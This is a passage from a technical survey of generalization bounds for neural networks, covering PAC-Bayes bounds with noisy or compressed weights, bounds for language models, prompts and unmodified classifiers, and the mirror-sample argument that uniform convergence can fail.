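Spreading Q over many hypotheses lowers the divergence. Suppose P gives equal weight to all 2¹²⁸ functions on the bit strings. For a single function that fits the sample, the divergence is 128 ln 2, and the theorem limits its error to 77%. The unbiased learner picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, which halves the divergence to 64 ln 2 and limits the learner's average error to 54%. This bound is still above the trivial 50%, and the learner's actual average error is 25%. The marginal-likelihood bound applies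 the same idea to neural networks.

### Gaussian noise on the weights

For a network with d weights, a common choice is a prior centred on some weights w₀ with standard deviation s, and a posterior centred on the trained weights w with standard deviation σ. If both are Gaussian, with independent noise on each weight, then

KL(Q‖P) = |w − w₀|² / 2s² + (d/2) · ( σ²/s² − 1 − ln(σ²/s²) ).

The posterior describes a noisy network, whose weights we draw again for each prediction. The term with d is zero if σ = s and grows as the noise shrinks below that level. With σ = s/10, it is 1.8 per weight, or about 850,000 for a network with 471,000 weights, which would make the bound useless with 55,000 examples.

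If the training error stays low over a wide region around w, we can use large noise and keep the d term small. At a sharp minimum, large noise raises the training error ε̂(Q), while small noise raises the divergence. One definition of sharpness is the difference between the training error with noise and without it.

The first term grows with the square of the distance from the prior's centre. A larger s shrinks this term, but it also makes σ/s smaller and the d term larger. Centring the prior on the random starting weights instead of on zero often helps, since training may leave the weights much closer to where they started than to zero. This choice is allowed because the starting weights do not depend on the data.

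Sharpness alone is not a reliable measure of a function, because it also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a network of ReLUs, we can multiply a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing any output. Adding the same noise to the outgoing weights then changes the output far more than before. The distance from w₀ also changes, so two networks that compute the same function can have different PAC-Bayes bounds.

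Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to 67%. When they instead classified images by comparing the noisy network's last-hidden-layer activations with those of training images, accuracy was 84%, so much of the damage came from the final layer. A PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy network has to include the added error, even though nobody intends to use the network with noise.

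### From the average to a single network

The theorem bounds the average error of networks drawn from Q, but not the error of the trained network w or any other particular network. A majority vote over Q is one way to get a deterministic classifier. When the vote is wrong on an example, at least half of Q is wrong on it, so the vote's error is at most 2ε(Q).

Another way is to draw one network from Q and keep it. "Disintegrated" bounds cover this case. Let Q_S be the posterior that a fixed algorithm produces from S. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q_S,

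kl( ε̂(h) ‖ ε(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q_S(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

The proof again uses Markov's inequality, this time on e^φ(h) P(h)/Q_S(h). Averaging this quantity over h drawn from Q_S gives the average of e^φ(h) under P, whose expectation over samples is at most 2√m. The result is algorithm-dependent because it covers one posterior per sample rather than all posteriors.

A log ratio that varies with the network drawn replaces the divergence. If P and Q_S are Gaussians of equal width with a divergence of 5,000, the ratio has a standard deviation of 100, so making the bound hold for a single network loosens it only slightly. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) gives a version that does not vary with the network drawn. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which for these two Gaussians is α times the KL divergence.

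Research on this conversion continues. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) applies disintegrated bounds to voting classifiers. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) derives bounds on single hypotheses from ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, partly because earlier methods restricted the type of distribution or did not let the user choose the hypothesis. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) extends PAC-Bayes theory to random sets of hypotheses.

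One can also choose noise small enough that it barely changes any margin, as in the spectral-norm bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. But *Explaining generalization in deep learning* proves that bounds of this kind cannot be tighter than a uniform bound over the hypotheses that training tends to return.

### The first informative bounds for deep networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first informative bounds for networks with many more parameters than examples. They trained networks to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. One network had a single hidden layer of 600 ReLUs and about 471,000 weights. After ordinary training, they added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted the noise's centre and size separately for each weight to minimize the bound. They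 centred the prior on the random starting weights.

The resulting noisy network had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and a divergence of 5,144. Dividing the divergence by 55,000 gives 0.094, and the largest true error ε for which kl(2.8%‖ε) stays at about that value is 16.1%. The square-root version of the bound would have given about 24%. The divergence averages only 0.011 per weight, so most weights could keep nearly as much noise as the prior had.

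For random labels, the same procedure gave a divergence of about 201,000 and a bound above 100%. The bound therefore distinguished true labels from random ones. But it applies to the noisy network, not to the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used compression to define the prior. They removed many of a trained network's weights, rounded the rest to a few shared values, and gave higher prior probability to networks with smaller compressed files. They also allowed for some noise in the remaining weights. On ImageNet, their bound on the error of a compressed MobileNet, a small image classifier, was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. On MNIST, their bound was about 46% for a network with a test error of about 1%.

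Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, shortened the description further by training in a subspace. They adjusted a short vector v, and a fixed random matrix converted it into changes to all the network's weights. Storing v with rounded (quantized) entries was then enough to reconstruct the network. The error bounds for these quantized networks were 11.6% on MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

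Two years later, Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The usual loss of a language model is the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or part of a word), which has no upper limit. To limit it, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform part has weight α and the vocabulary has V tokens, the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α).

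They trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and restricted its weight updates to a low-dimensional subspace. Their bound on its loss was 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. Their bound on how often its top prediction is wrong was 96.4%. The model predicts text much less well than an ordinary GPT-2 because the bound requires severe compression.

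### Priors learned from part of the data

The prior P can depend on some of the training examples if we compute the bound on the others. We might train a network on half of the sample, centre P on the resulting weights, and then continue training on the other half to obtain Q. The theorem holds for the second half because P doesn't depend on it. The divergence between Q and P is usually much smaller than it would be if P were centred on a random starting point.

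The 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 that Wilson cites from Lotfi and colleagues used such a prior, while the 58.2% bound did not. This weakens the 16.6% bound's support for Wilson's argument, because a short description of the changes to a network that has already learned from part of the data does not show that the network itself is simple. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021) also used priors learned from data. Göring and colleagues list that paper's MNIST bound as about 2.3%, for a noisy network with a test error of 1.4%.

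Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set and then fitted a noisy network around it. The bound was 14.0% and the test error 11.3%, but the divergence was only 1.6, which means the remaining data had hardly changed the network. When they used a compression bound instead, the stored changes took about 30 bytes, and the second stage of training improved the network marginally at best.

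Such a bound is close to an ordinary test-set bound on the first network. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) leaves out data-dependent priors because, on CIFAR-10, they amount to a train-test split with more complicated mathematics. It also reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

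### Five recent approaches

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a prompt, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of a fine-tuned language model. Both use a weighted union bound. Bazinet et al. and Göring et al. use held-out data to help bound the error of unmodified image classifiers, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) does the same for language models.

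| Work | What the bound covers | Category | Held-out data or learned prior | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | One prompt for a fixed language model | Non-uniform | Neither, for the best bound | 46.8% error | 11.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A quantized update to a language model | Non-uniform | Neither | Accuracy 6 to 11 points below the measured value | Accuracy on training prompts |
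| Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Outside the 2020 grid, since it needs extra inputs | Held-out labelled and unlabelled images | 17.4% error | 5.8% |
| Göring and colleagues | Unmodified ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Outside the grid, for the same reason | Held-out folds and unlabelled images | 12.4% error | 4.3% |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Unmodified GPT-2 Small | Uniform, over sets of features | All the text is held out | 14.8 bits | 7.4 bits |

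### Prompts as hypotheses

If we keep a language model fixed and change only its prompt, each prompt defines a hypothesis. A language model can also supply the prior over prompts, since it assigns a probability to any text. Victor Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and obtained bounds within a few points of the test error on large datasets. Madras and colleagues tried it with only 150 to 300 examples.

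They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contained hate speech. A search algorithm repeatedly edited the prompt to minimize the bound. For the prior, they used the probability of the prompt given a short handwritten text about the task. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which had a log-probability of −17.4 and therefore added 17.4 to the capacity. Without the handwritten text, the search found a different prompt and a bound of 88%.

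When the search maximized accuracy instead, it found a long prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its log-probability was −83 and its bound was vacuous. Its test error was 14.1%, compared with 11.2% for the short prompt. The difference fits the idea that penalizing improbable prompts reduces overfitting, but the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

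Madras and colleagues also tried a prior based on prompts from an earlier search on the same task. The bound was 69.5% and the test error 10.4%. They do not say whether the earlier search used separate data. If it did not, the theorem does not apply. The theorem behind all of these bounds also assumes a fixed m, but the search tested promising prompts on more examples, so m depended on the results.

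### Language models after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

The weight changes from normal fine-tuning would take too many bits to describe. Zhu and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned model as a teacher and trained a second copy of the base model, the student, to imitate it. Training could change only 16 numbers in each of 249 parts of the student network. After rounding to five levels, these 3,984 numbers could be stored in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, depending on the task. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the same small set of numbers directly with reinforcement learning gave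 bounds that were 15 points lower on average.

A language model chooses its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues handled this by drawing a random number for every possible token at each position and picking the token with the highest sum of score and random number. With the right distribution for these numbers, each token keeps its original probability. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply.

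For mathematics, the description is 7,726 bits long, which adds about 5,400 to the capacity. With 456,285 prompts, this lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 7.7 points. Estimating the student's accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts lowers it by about 3 more points. Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy.

The bound is tight largely because the dataset is large and most of its prompts serve as held-out data. Each training run had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 prompts. Even counting the trials with different learning rates, more than four fifths of the mathematics prompts played no part in setting the weights. The theorem allows this because it holds for any hypothesis, however it was found. With only 12,800 prompts, the description alone would add about 46 points to the bound. An ordinary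 test-set bound on the unused prompts would be tighter than this one.

The guarantee also requires that the base model did not depend on the sample. This is hard to verify when the prompts come from public datasets that may have been in the model's original training data. The same concern applies to the prompt bounds.

Zhu and colleagues use the square-root form of the bound, which is not the tightest available. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) studies models that evaluate other models' answers. It uses an inequality in the style of Olivier Catoni and reports that this inequality gives the tightest guarantees in that setting.

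### Unmodified image classifiers

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a network f through a surrogate h that is easier to bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

ε(f) ≤ ε(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) ).

Measuring disagreement requires only unlabeled inputs that neither network was trained on. The complexity of f does not appear in the bound, and the method makes no assumption about how f was trained.

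The target was a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10. With the PAC-Bayes surrogate described earlier, the bound was 28.1%, half of it from disagreement. A compressed surrogate gave 35.1%. A norm-based bound for the same network was about 4 × 10²¹ percent. The lowest bound, 17.4%, came from the simplest surrogate, another ResNet-18 trained on a random subset of the training images. The images left out serve as a test set for this surrogate, so its bound needs no complexity term.

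The sum is loose because it counts every disagreement as a mistake by f, even when f is right and h is wrong. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If they had used the labels of those images, an ordinary test-set bound on f would have been about 6.5%. The method is therefore useful mainly when new inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

They also applied it to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify product reviews as positive or negative. For both models, the bound on the error rate was below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. These surrogates were compressed to about 2 kilobytes.

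Göring and colleagues use a surrogate that needs no training of its own. They split the training set into five folds and train a network on four of them. For each image in the remaining fold, they find the training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer and take a majority vote of their labels. The bound adds the error of this nearest-neighbour classifier, its disagreement with the network trained on four folds, and that network's disagreement with one trained on all the data. The last term uses unlabelled test images.

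For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for sampling error raised their sum from 8.7% to 12.4%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on the same data, the bound was 99.3% and the test error was 37.1%.

One could measure the fold network's error directly using the labels in the held-out fold. That error cannot exceed the sum of the first two rates, so the nearest-neighbour step makes the bound looser. The step is meant to show whether generalization depends on images of the same class having similar activations. To test this, Göring and colleagues trained networks on pictures of house numbers with a penalty for similar activations within a class. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell towards chance. The penalty applied to every hidden layer,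 so it may have damaged more than the similarity it was meant to remove.

### Sparse features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2B

A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates another model's internal activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal inserted one into GPT-2 Small and another into Gemma-2B. They restricted each autoencoder to a pool of P features from its dictionary of M and took a union bound over all pools of that size. Because the language model and the autoencoder were fixed beforehand, they only had to account for the choice of pool.

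The bound is the sum of the restricted model's loss on 70,000 new pieces of text, the loss due to the autoencoder's errors, a term for text that needs features outside the pool, and the capacity term. For GPT-2, the bound was 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a random-guessing loss of 15.62. For Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60, the measured loss 6.43, and the random-guessing loss 17.97.

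Almost all of the difference between the bound and the measurement comes from the capacity term, which was about 7 bits for GPT-2. GPT-2's pool contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate the logarithm of the number of possible pools as P ln(eM/P), or about 24,600. But choosing 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is only about 1,050. Using this count would reduce the capacity term from 7 bits to about 1.4.

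When the pool contains nearly every feature, P ln(eM/P) is almost equal to M, so the capacity term reflects the size chosen for the autoencoder's dictionary more than any sparsity in the language model. Gemma-2B's dictionary has 16,384 features, a third fewer than GPT-2's, which lowers its capacity term. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal interpret Gemma-2B's better results as a sign that larger models have more compressible representations. They have some separate evidence for this. When they selected the pools from only about 1,000 pieces of text, 33% of new text needed features outside the pool for GPT-2, compared with 10% for Gemma-2B.

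They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. With 70,000 pieces of text, that bound would exceed GPT-2's measured loss by less than 0.1 bits. They prefer their less direct approach because they want to connect generalization with the model's internal structure.

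## Where uniform convergence fails even when the algorithm is taken into account

Most of the informative bounds in the last section cover compressed or noisy networks, or rely on held-out data. For an unmodified trained network, the usual approach is to prove a uniform bound over a class of networks that training stays within. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues ruled out using the class of all networks, but left open whether a much smaller class, chosen with the algorithm in mind, would work. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems in which no class is small enough for this approach to work.

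### Norm bounds that grow with the sample

They first measured how existing bounds change with the number of training examples m. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, which made networks trained on samples of different sizes comparable.

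The test error fell like m^(−0.43), while the distance between the starting weights and the trained weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. These last two quantities are in the numerators of the spectral bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, so both bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68 despite the √m in their denominators. At these rates, ten times as many examples would cut the test error by almost two thirds and make the bounds nearly five times as large. A VC bound is large, but it shrinks like 1/√m for a fixed network.

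A norm bound could measure distance from a better centre than the starting weights. To test whether this would help, Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on independent samples. The distance between the trained networks also grew with the sample size m, so any ball containing both must grow too, wherever its centre is.

Whether the bounds grow with the sample size m depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds fell as m^(−0.23), though the test error fell faster, as m^(−0.44). With a single hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds hardly changed with m. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, reducing the batch size raised the bounds about a hundredfold while slightly lowering the test error, possibly because small batches add noise to the weights, which increases their norms without harming the network's predictions.

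### The tightest uniform bound

These measurements concern particular bounds, and a bound that uses a better norm might behave differently. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore asked how small a uniform bound could be for a given algorithm and distribution.

Choose a set 𝒮 of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. Keep only the hypotheses that the algorithm returns on samples in 𝒮, and call this class H_𝒮. Then take the worst gap that remains,

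max over S in 𝒮 and h in H_𝒮 of |ε(h) − ε̂_S(h)|,

where ε̂_S(h) is the error of h on S, whether or not the algorithm trained h on S. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform bound is the smallest value that any choice of 𝒮 can give.

Computing this bound requires knowing D, so nobody could do it in practice. But every bound that limits the absolute gap uniformly over a class containing the algorithm's typical outputs is at least this large. If this bound is vacuous, all of those bounds are too, even with a better norm or a more careful proof.

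The difficulty comes from the order of the quantifiers. We can discard only one set of samples for the whole class, so a hypothesis trained on S must also have a small gap on every other sample in 𝒮, including samples on which the algorithm would not return it.

### A linear classifier and its mirror sample

The simplest example uses a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal s with a few coordinates and a noise vector z with D coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is s = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise is Gaussian and independent of the label, with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so |z|² is close to 32.

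The classifier computes h(x) = w·s + v·z and predicts its sign. Its weights start at zero, and one gradient step adds yᵢsᵢ to w and yᵢzᵢ to v for each training example. The trained weights are

w = 2mu and v = Σ yᵢzᵢ.

On any example, the signal contributes y·w·s = 4m|u|² = 4 to the margin. The noise contribution depends on whether the example was in the sample. For training example i, the margin is

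yᵢh(xᵢ) = 4 + |zᵢ|² + yᵢ zᵢ·Σ_{j≠i} yⱼzⱼ.

The last term has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D), which is small if D is much larger than m. With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the standard deviation is about 1, so the training margins are all close to 36 and the training error is zero.

A new example has noise unrelated to v, so its margin is 4 plus a random term that again has a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier gets it wrong only if this term is below −4, which has a probability of about 0.004%.

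Now reverse the noise part of every training example while keeping its signal and label. The margin on the i-th example of this mirror sample S′ is

4 − |zᵢ|² − yᵢ zᵢ·Σ_{j≠i} yⱼzⱼ,

which is close to −28. The classifier therefore gets every example in S′ wrong. But S′ is exactly as likely as S, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution when we reverse its sign.

This is enough to make the tightest uniform bound nearly vacuous. Take any set 𝒮 with probability at least 1 − δ, draw a sample S, and consider four things that could go wrong:

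- S is not in 𝒮, which has probability at most δ.
- S′ is not in 𝒮, which also has probability at most δ, since S′ has the same distribution as S.
- The classifier trained on S has a true error above ε, which has probability at most δ when D is large enough.
- That classifier gets some example in S′ right, which has probability below δ when D is large enough.

The union bound gives a probability of at least 1 − 4δ that none of these four events happens, so if δ is below 1/4, at least one sample S avoids them all. The classifier trained on that S belongs to H_𝒮, and S′ belongs to 𝒮. The classifier's true error is at most ε and its error on S′ is 1, so the worst gap is at least 1 − ε. The theorem holds whenever D is at least a constant times both m ln(m/δ) and m ln(1/ε).

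The bound is close to 100 percentage points even if every classifier left in the class has a tiny true error. The usual norm bound is no better. Its main term is ΛB/(γ√m), where Λ, the length of the full weight vector, is about 6√m and cancels the √m in the denominator. With inputs of length B = 5.7 and margins of γ = 36, this term is about 0.94 for every m, as long as D stays much larger than m.

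If we set v to zero, we get a classifier with only a few weights, and an ordinary uniform bound for it is small. But that bound does not apply to the classifier that training returned.

### Two concentric spheres

The linear example has noise coordinates built into it. Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect on a task without such coordinates, using a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread uniformly over two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1, and the task was to classify each point by its sphere. They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64, on samples of 4,096 to 65,536 points.

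The test error fell like m^(−0.5). The mirror sample is the training set with every point moved straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and its label swapped. It is again as likely as the original, because the points are uniform on both spheres. The network misclassified every point in the mirror sample, even when there were about 60,000 of them. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier.

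Plots of the network's decision boundary show that it bends near a training point, far enough to put the closest point on the other sphere in the wrong class. Random test points are rarely close to a training point in 1,000 dimensions, so these bends hardly affect the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small fluctuations that depend on the sample.

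The evidence for the ReLU network is experimental because there is no formula for its trained weights, but there is a proof for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer. The effect also depends on the task. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified both the test points and the mirror sample perfectly, so the argument gave no lower bound.

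### Non-uniform and PAC-Bayes bounds

Letting the bound vary with the hypothesis does not avoid the problem. A capacity f(h) has one value for each h, which must bound the gap of h on every sample in 𝒮. For a share of at least 1 − 4δ of all samples S, 𝒮 also contains S′, so f(h) must be at least 1 − ε for the classifier h trained on S. A bound such as |w|/√m, which depends only on the learned weights, is therefore nearly vacuous for most of the classifiers that training returns.

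A bound whose capacity f(h, S) also depends on the sample can avoid this failure. For the classifier trained on S, the capacity must be large when evaluated on S′, but it can be small when evaluated on S, which is the only case that matters in practice. For instance, the realizable VC bound, restated for all hypotheses in the class, takes the trivial value of 100% whenever h makes mistakes on the sample.

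A bound that uses the sample only through a margin can still fail. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the standard approach, which combines a margin error with a uniform bound on the margin loss, cannot give an error bound below 50% with probability 1 − δ for any fixed margin γ.

They also extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds for a single, noise-free network. The kl divergence in a PAC-Bayes theorem is small only if the noisy network's training error and true error are close, regardless of which is larger. One approach extends the bound to the original network by adding the amounts by which the noise changes the training error and the true error. The resulting bound is at least e^(−3/2), or about 22%, of the tightest uniform bound, minus a small correction. In the linear example, the bound is therefore at least 22% − ε, although the error is at most ε. Such a bound need not be vacuous, but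 it cannot approach the true error no matter how much data we have. A similar result holds for the other common approach, which uses noise too weak to change the margins much.

These results do not cover bounds on the noisy or compressed network itself. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and noise may make informative bounds possible by suppressing the part of the network that corresponds to v.

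### How far the result reaches

The theorems concern particular distributions and training methods. None of the examples uses explicit regularization, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* repeats the original paper's caveat that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay. The theorems also concern only the absolute gap between training error and true error, so a training error far above the true error counts as a failure.

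These failures are consistent with the classical result that a class must have uniform convergence to be PAC learnable. Chatterjee and Zielinski explain that learnability requires success on every distribution, while the puzzle about deep networks concerns one algorithm on one distribution. An algorithm can do well on that distribution even if the class of its typical outputs is not learnable.

Later summaries often claim more than the theorem states. In their survey, Leroux and colleagues write that uniform bounds for any class of models chosen before seeing the data "must be vacuous in deep learning", which is false in general. For example, we can choose the set of all networks that fit in a 1,000-byte file before seeing any data, and with 50,000 examples, the 24-point limit on the gap calculated earlier holds for every network in it. Networks trained to be compressible can also be accurate,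 as Lotfi and colleagues' 11.6% bound on MNIST shows.

The survey attributes the failure to models in such sets that memorize random noise. That argument comes from the random-label experiments and applies to the class of all networks. The 2019 proof works even after we discard every hypothesis with a true error above ε, so models that predict badly can't be the cause. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) also omits the conditions and describes the result as an argument that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning.

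### Gaps in the harmless direction

In the mirror argument, the classifier has a true error near 0 but an error of 1 on S′, so it looks much worse on S′ than it is. To guarantee good predictions, we only need to rule out the opposite case, in which a bad classifier looks good on the sample. Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that the example shows uniform convergence can fail to guarantee that an algorithm has *poor* accuracy.

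Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, explain why no similar theorem is possible for the one-sided gap, ε(h) − ε̂_S(h). If an algorithm's outputs on typical samples have true error at most ε, we can restrict the class to those outputs. Every hypothesis in the class then has a one-sided gap of at most ε on any sample. But choosing this class requires knowing that the true error is small, so the bound does not explain why it is small.

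Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated the objection and replied that existing techniques in effect bound the gap in both directions and are hard to make one-sided. Rademacher complexity, for example, uses random signs that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the same number limits how far the true error can exceed the training error and how far it can fall below it. The objection is correct about what the theorem rules out, but the bounds people had been using still fail.

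### Uniform convergence over interpolating predictors

Zhou and colleagues also found a form of uniform convergence that does work, in a linear regression problem with squared error. The inputs have a few signal features and very many junk features with a small total variance λ. The label is a linear function of the signal plus noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have a true error below σ².

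With so many features, many weight vectors interpolate the sample, fitting every noisy label exactly. The one with the smallest norm predicts well because its junk weights fit the noise in the training labels but have a negligible effect on predictions for new inputs. As long as λ grows more slowly than m, its true error approaches σ².

Uniform bounds on the absolute gap between training and true error can't show that the interpolator is nearly optimal, because the bound would have to approach σ². Any ball of weight vectors large enough to contain the interpolator also contains predictors whose gap grows without limit. Restricting the class to typical outputs of the algorithm still leaves a worst-case gap of at least 3σ², by another mirror argument. If there are no signal features, the labels are pure noise. If we then flip the signs of the junk features and retrain, the new predictor outputs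 −y on each original example with label y. Its squared error on the original sample averages 4σ², while its true error is σ².

The failure for balls also occurs in the harmful direction. Zhou and colleagues expected the one-sided gap to grow without limit too, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* when there is at least one signal feature. They agree, however, that the mirror argument itself has no one-sided version.

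The form of uniform convergence that works here covers only predictors that both interpolate the sample and have a low norm. If we allow norms up to α times the smallest possible one, the largest true error among these predictors approaches α²σ². With α = 1, this is σ², the best possible error. With a norm 10% above the minimum, the error is at most 21% higher in the limit. Both conditions are needed, because some interpolators predict badly and so do some low-norm predictors.

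Uniform convergence over interpolators uses a set of predictors that changes with the sample, rather than a fixed class. Realizable bounds have used this kind of uniform convergence since Valiant's original work. It also avoids the mirror argument, because a predictor trained on S does not interpolate S′, so it is not in the set for S′. When the training error is zero, the one-sided and two-sided gaps are the same.

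Constants matter far more here than in most learning theory, because a proof that the error approaches σ² requires a factor that approaches 1. A known bound of this general type had a factor of 200,000 ln³(m). Zhou and colleagues achieved the required factor for linear regression with Gaussian data, showing that this form of uniform convergence can explain interpolation in that setting. Whether it can do so for neural networks remains an open question.

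### Bounding a nearby surrogate

A different response is to apply uniform convergence to another predictor that behaves similarly. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the gap of a learned hypothesis h with the help of a surrogate Q:

ε(h) − ε̂(h) = [ε(h) − ε(Q)] + [ε(Q) − ε̂(Q)] + [ε̂(Q) − ε̂(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. The other two terms measure how much the surrogate differs from h, one on new data and the other on the sample.

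In a simplified version of the mirror example, the inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the label depends on whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner trains on 1,000 strings and answers correctly on every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training string. It almost certainly makes no training errors, because a flipped string is extremely unlikely to also be in the sample, and its true error is at most 1,000 in 2¹⁰⁰. But it gets every string in the flipped sample wrong, and that sample is as likely as the original, so even the tightest uniform bound on the gap between sample error and true error is close to 100 percentage points.

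To construct the surrogate, we discard the first 20 bits of every training string and redraw them at random for each prediction. Averaged over samples, the surrogate has the same true error as the original learner. On a flipped training string, it is wrong only if the new bits match the discarded ones, which happens about once in a million predictions. Reversing the sample no longer causes many errors, and uniform convergence holds for the surrogates. With these numbers, the bound of Negrea and colleagues limits the original learner's average gap to about 1.4 percentage points.

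For linear regression, they use a surrogate trained on labels without noise. Its generalization gap shrinks to zero under the conditions where the interpolator predicts well. The surrogate's error on the noisy training labels approaches σ², which accounts for the σ² in the interpolator's true error.

The choice of surrogate determines how much the bound explains. If we forget all 100 bits, the surrogate is the same for every sample and uniform convergence is trivial, but the decomposition only restates the original gap. If we forget none, the surrogate is the original learner. In both examples, the analysis of the remaining terms relies on knowing the distribution, whereas the surrogate certificates of 2026 use held-out data to measure these terms.

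### When the bound sees only the learned predictor

Bartlett and Long wanted a limit that applies to guarantees of good accuracy. They studied the least-norm interpolator on noisy data, where several existing results fail. For instance, adding independent noise to the labels makes the tangent-kernel bound of Arora and colleagues vacuous.

Their theorem covers any bound on the excess error (the true error minus the lowest possible one) that depends only on the learned predictor, the sample size m and δ, whether or not its proof uses uniform convergence. The bound must be valid for a broad set of distributions and must not get much worse when the sample grows by a factor of up to two. Any such bound is very loose for some distributions. For these, the interpolator's excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√m, yet for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability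 at least one half.

The proof compares two situations that produce the same predictors. In the first, the number of possible inputs is within a constant factor of the sample size, so some inputs occur several times in the sample and others once. The interpolator reproduces the noisy label of each input that occurs once. A new label for that input has fresh noise, so the expected squared error there is twice the noise variance, while the lowest achievable error is the noise variance itself. These inputs make up a sizeable share of the distribution, so the excess error stays above a positive constant.

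In the second situation, the inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat. The interpolator still fits the noise at the training inputs, but this does little harm because a new input almost never matches a training input.

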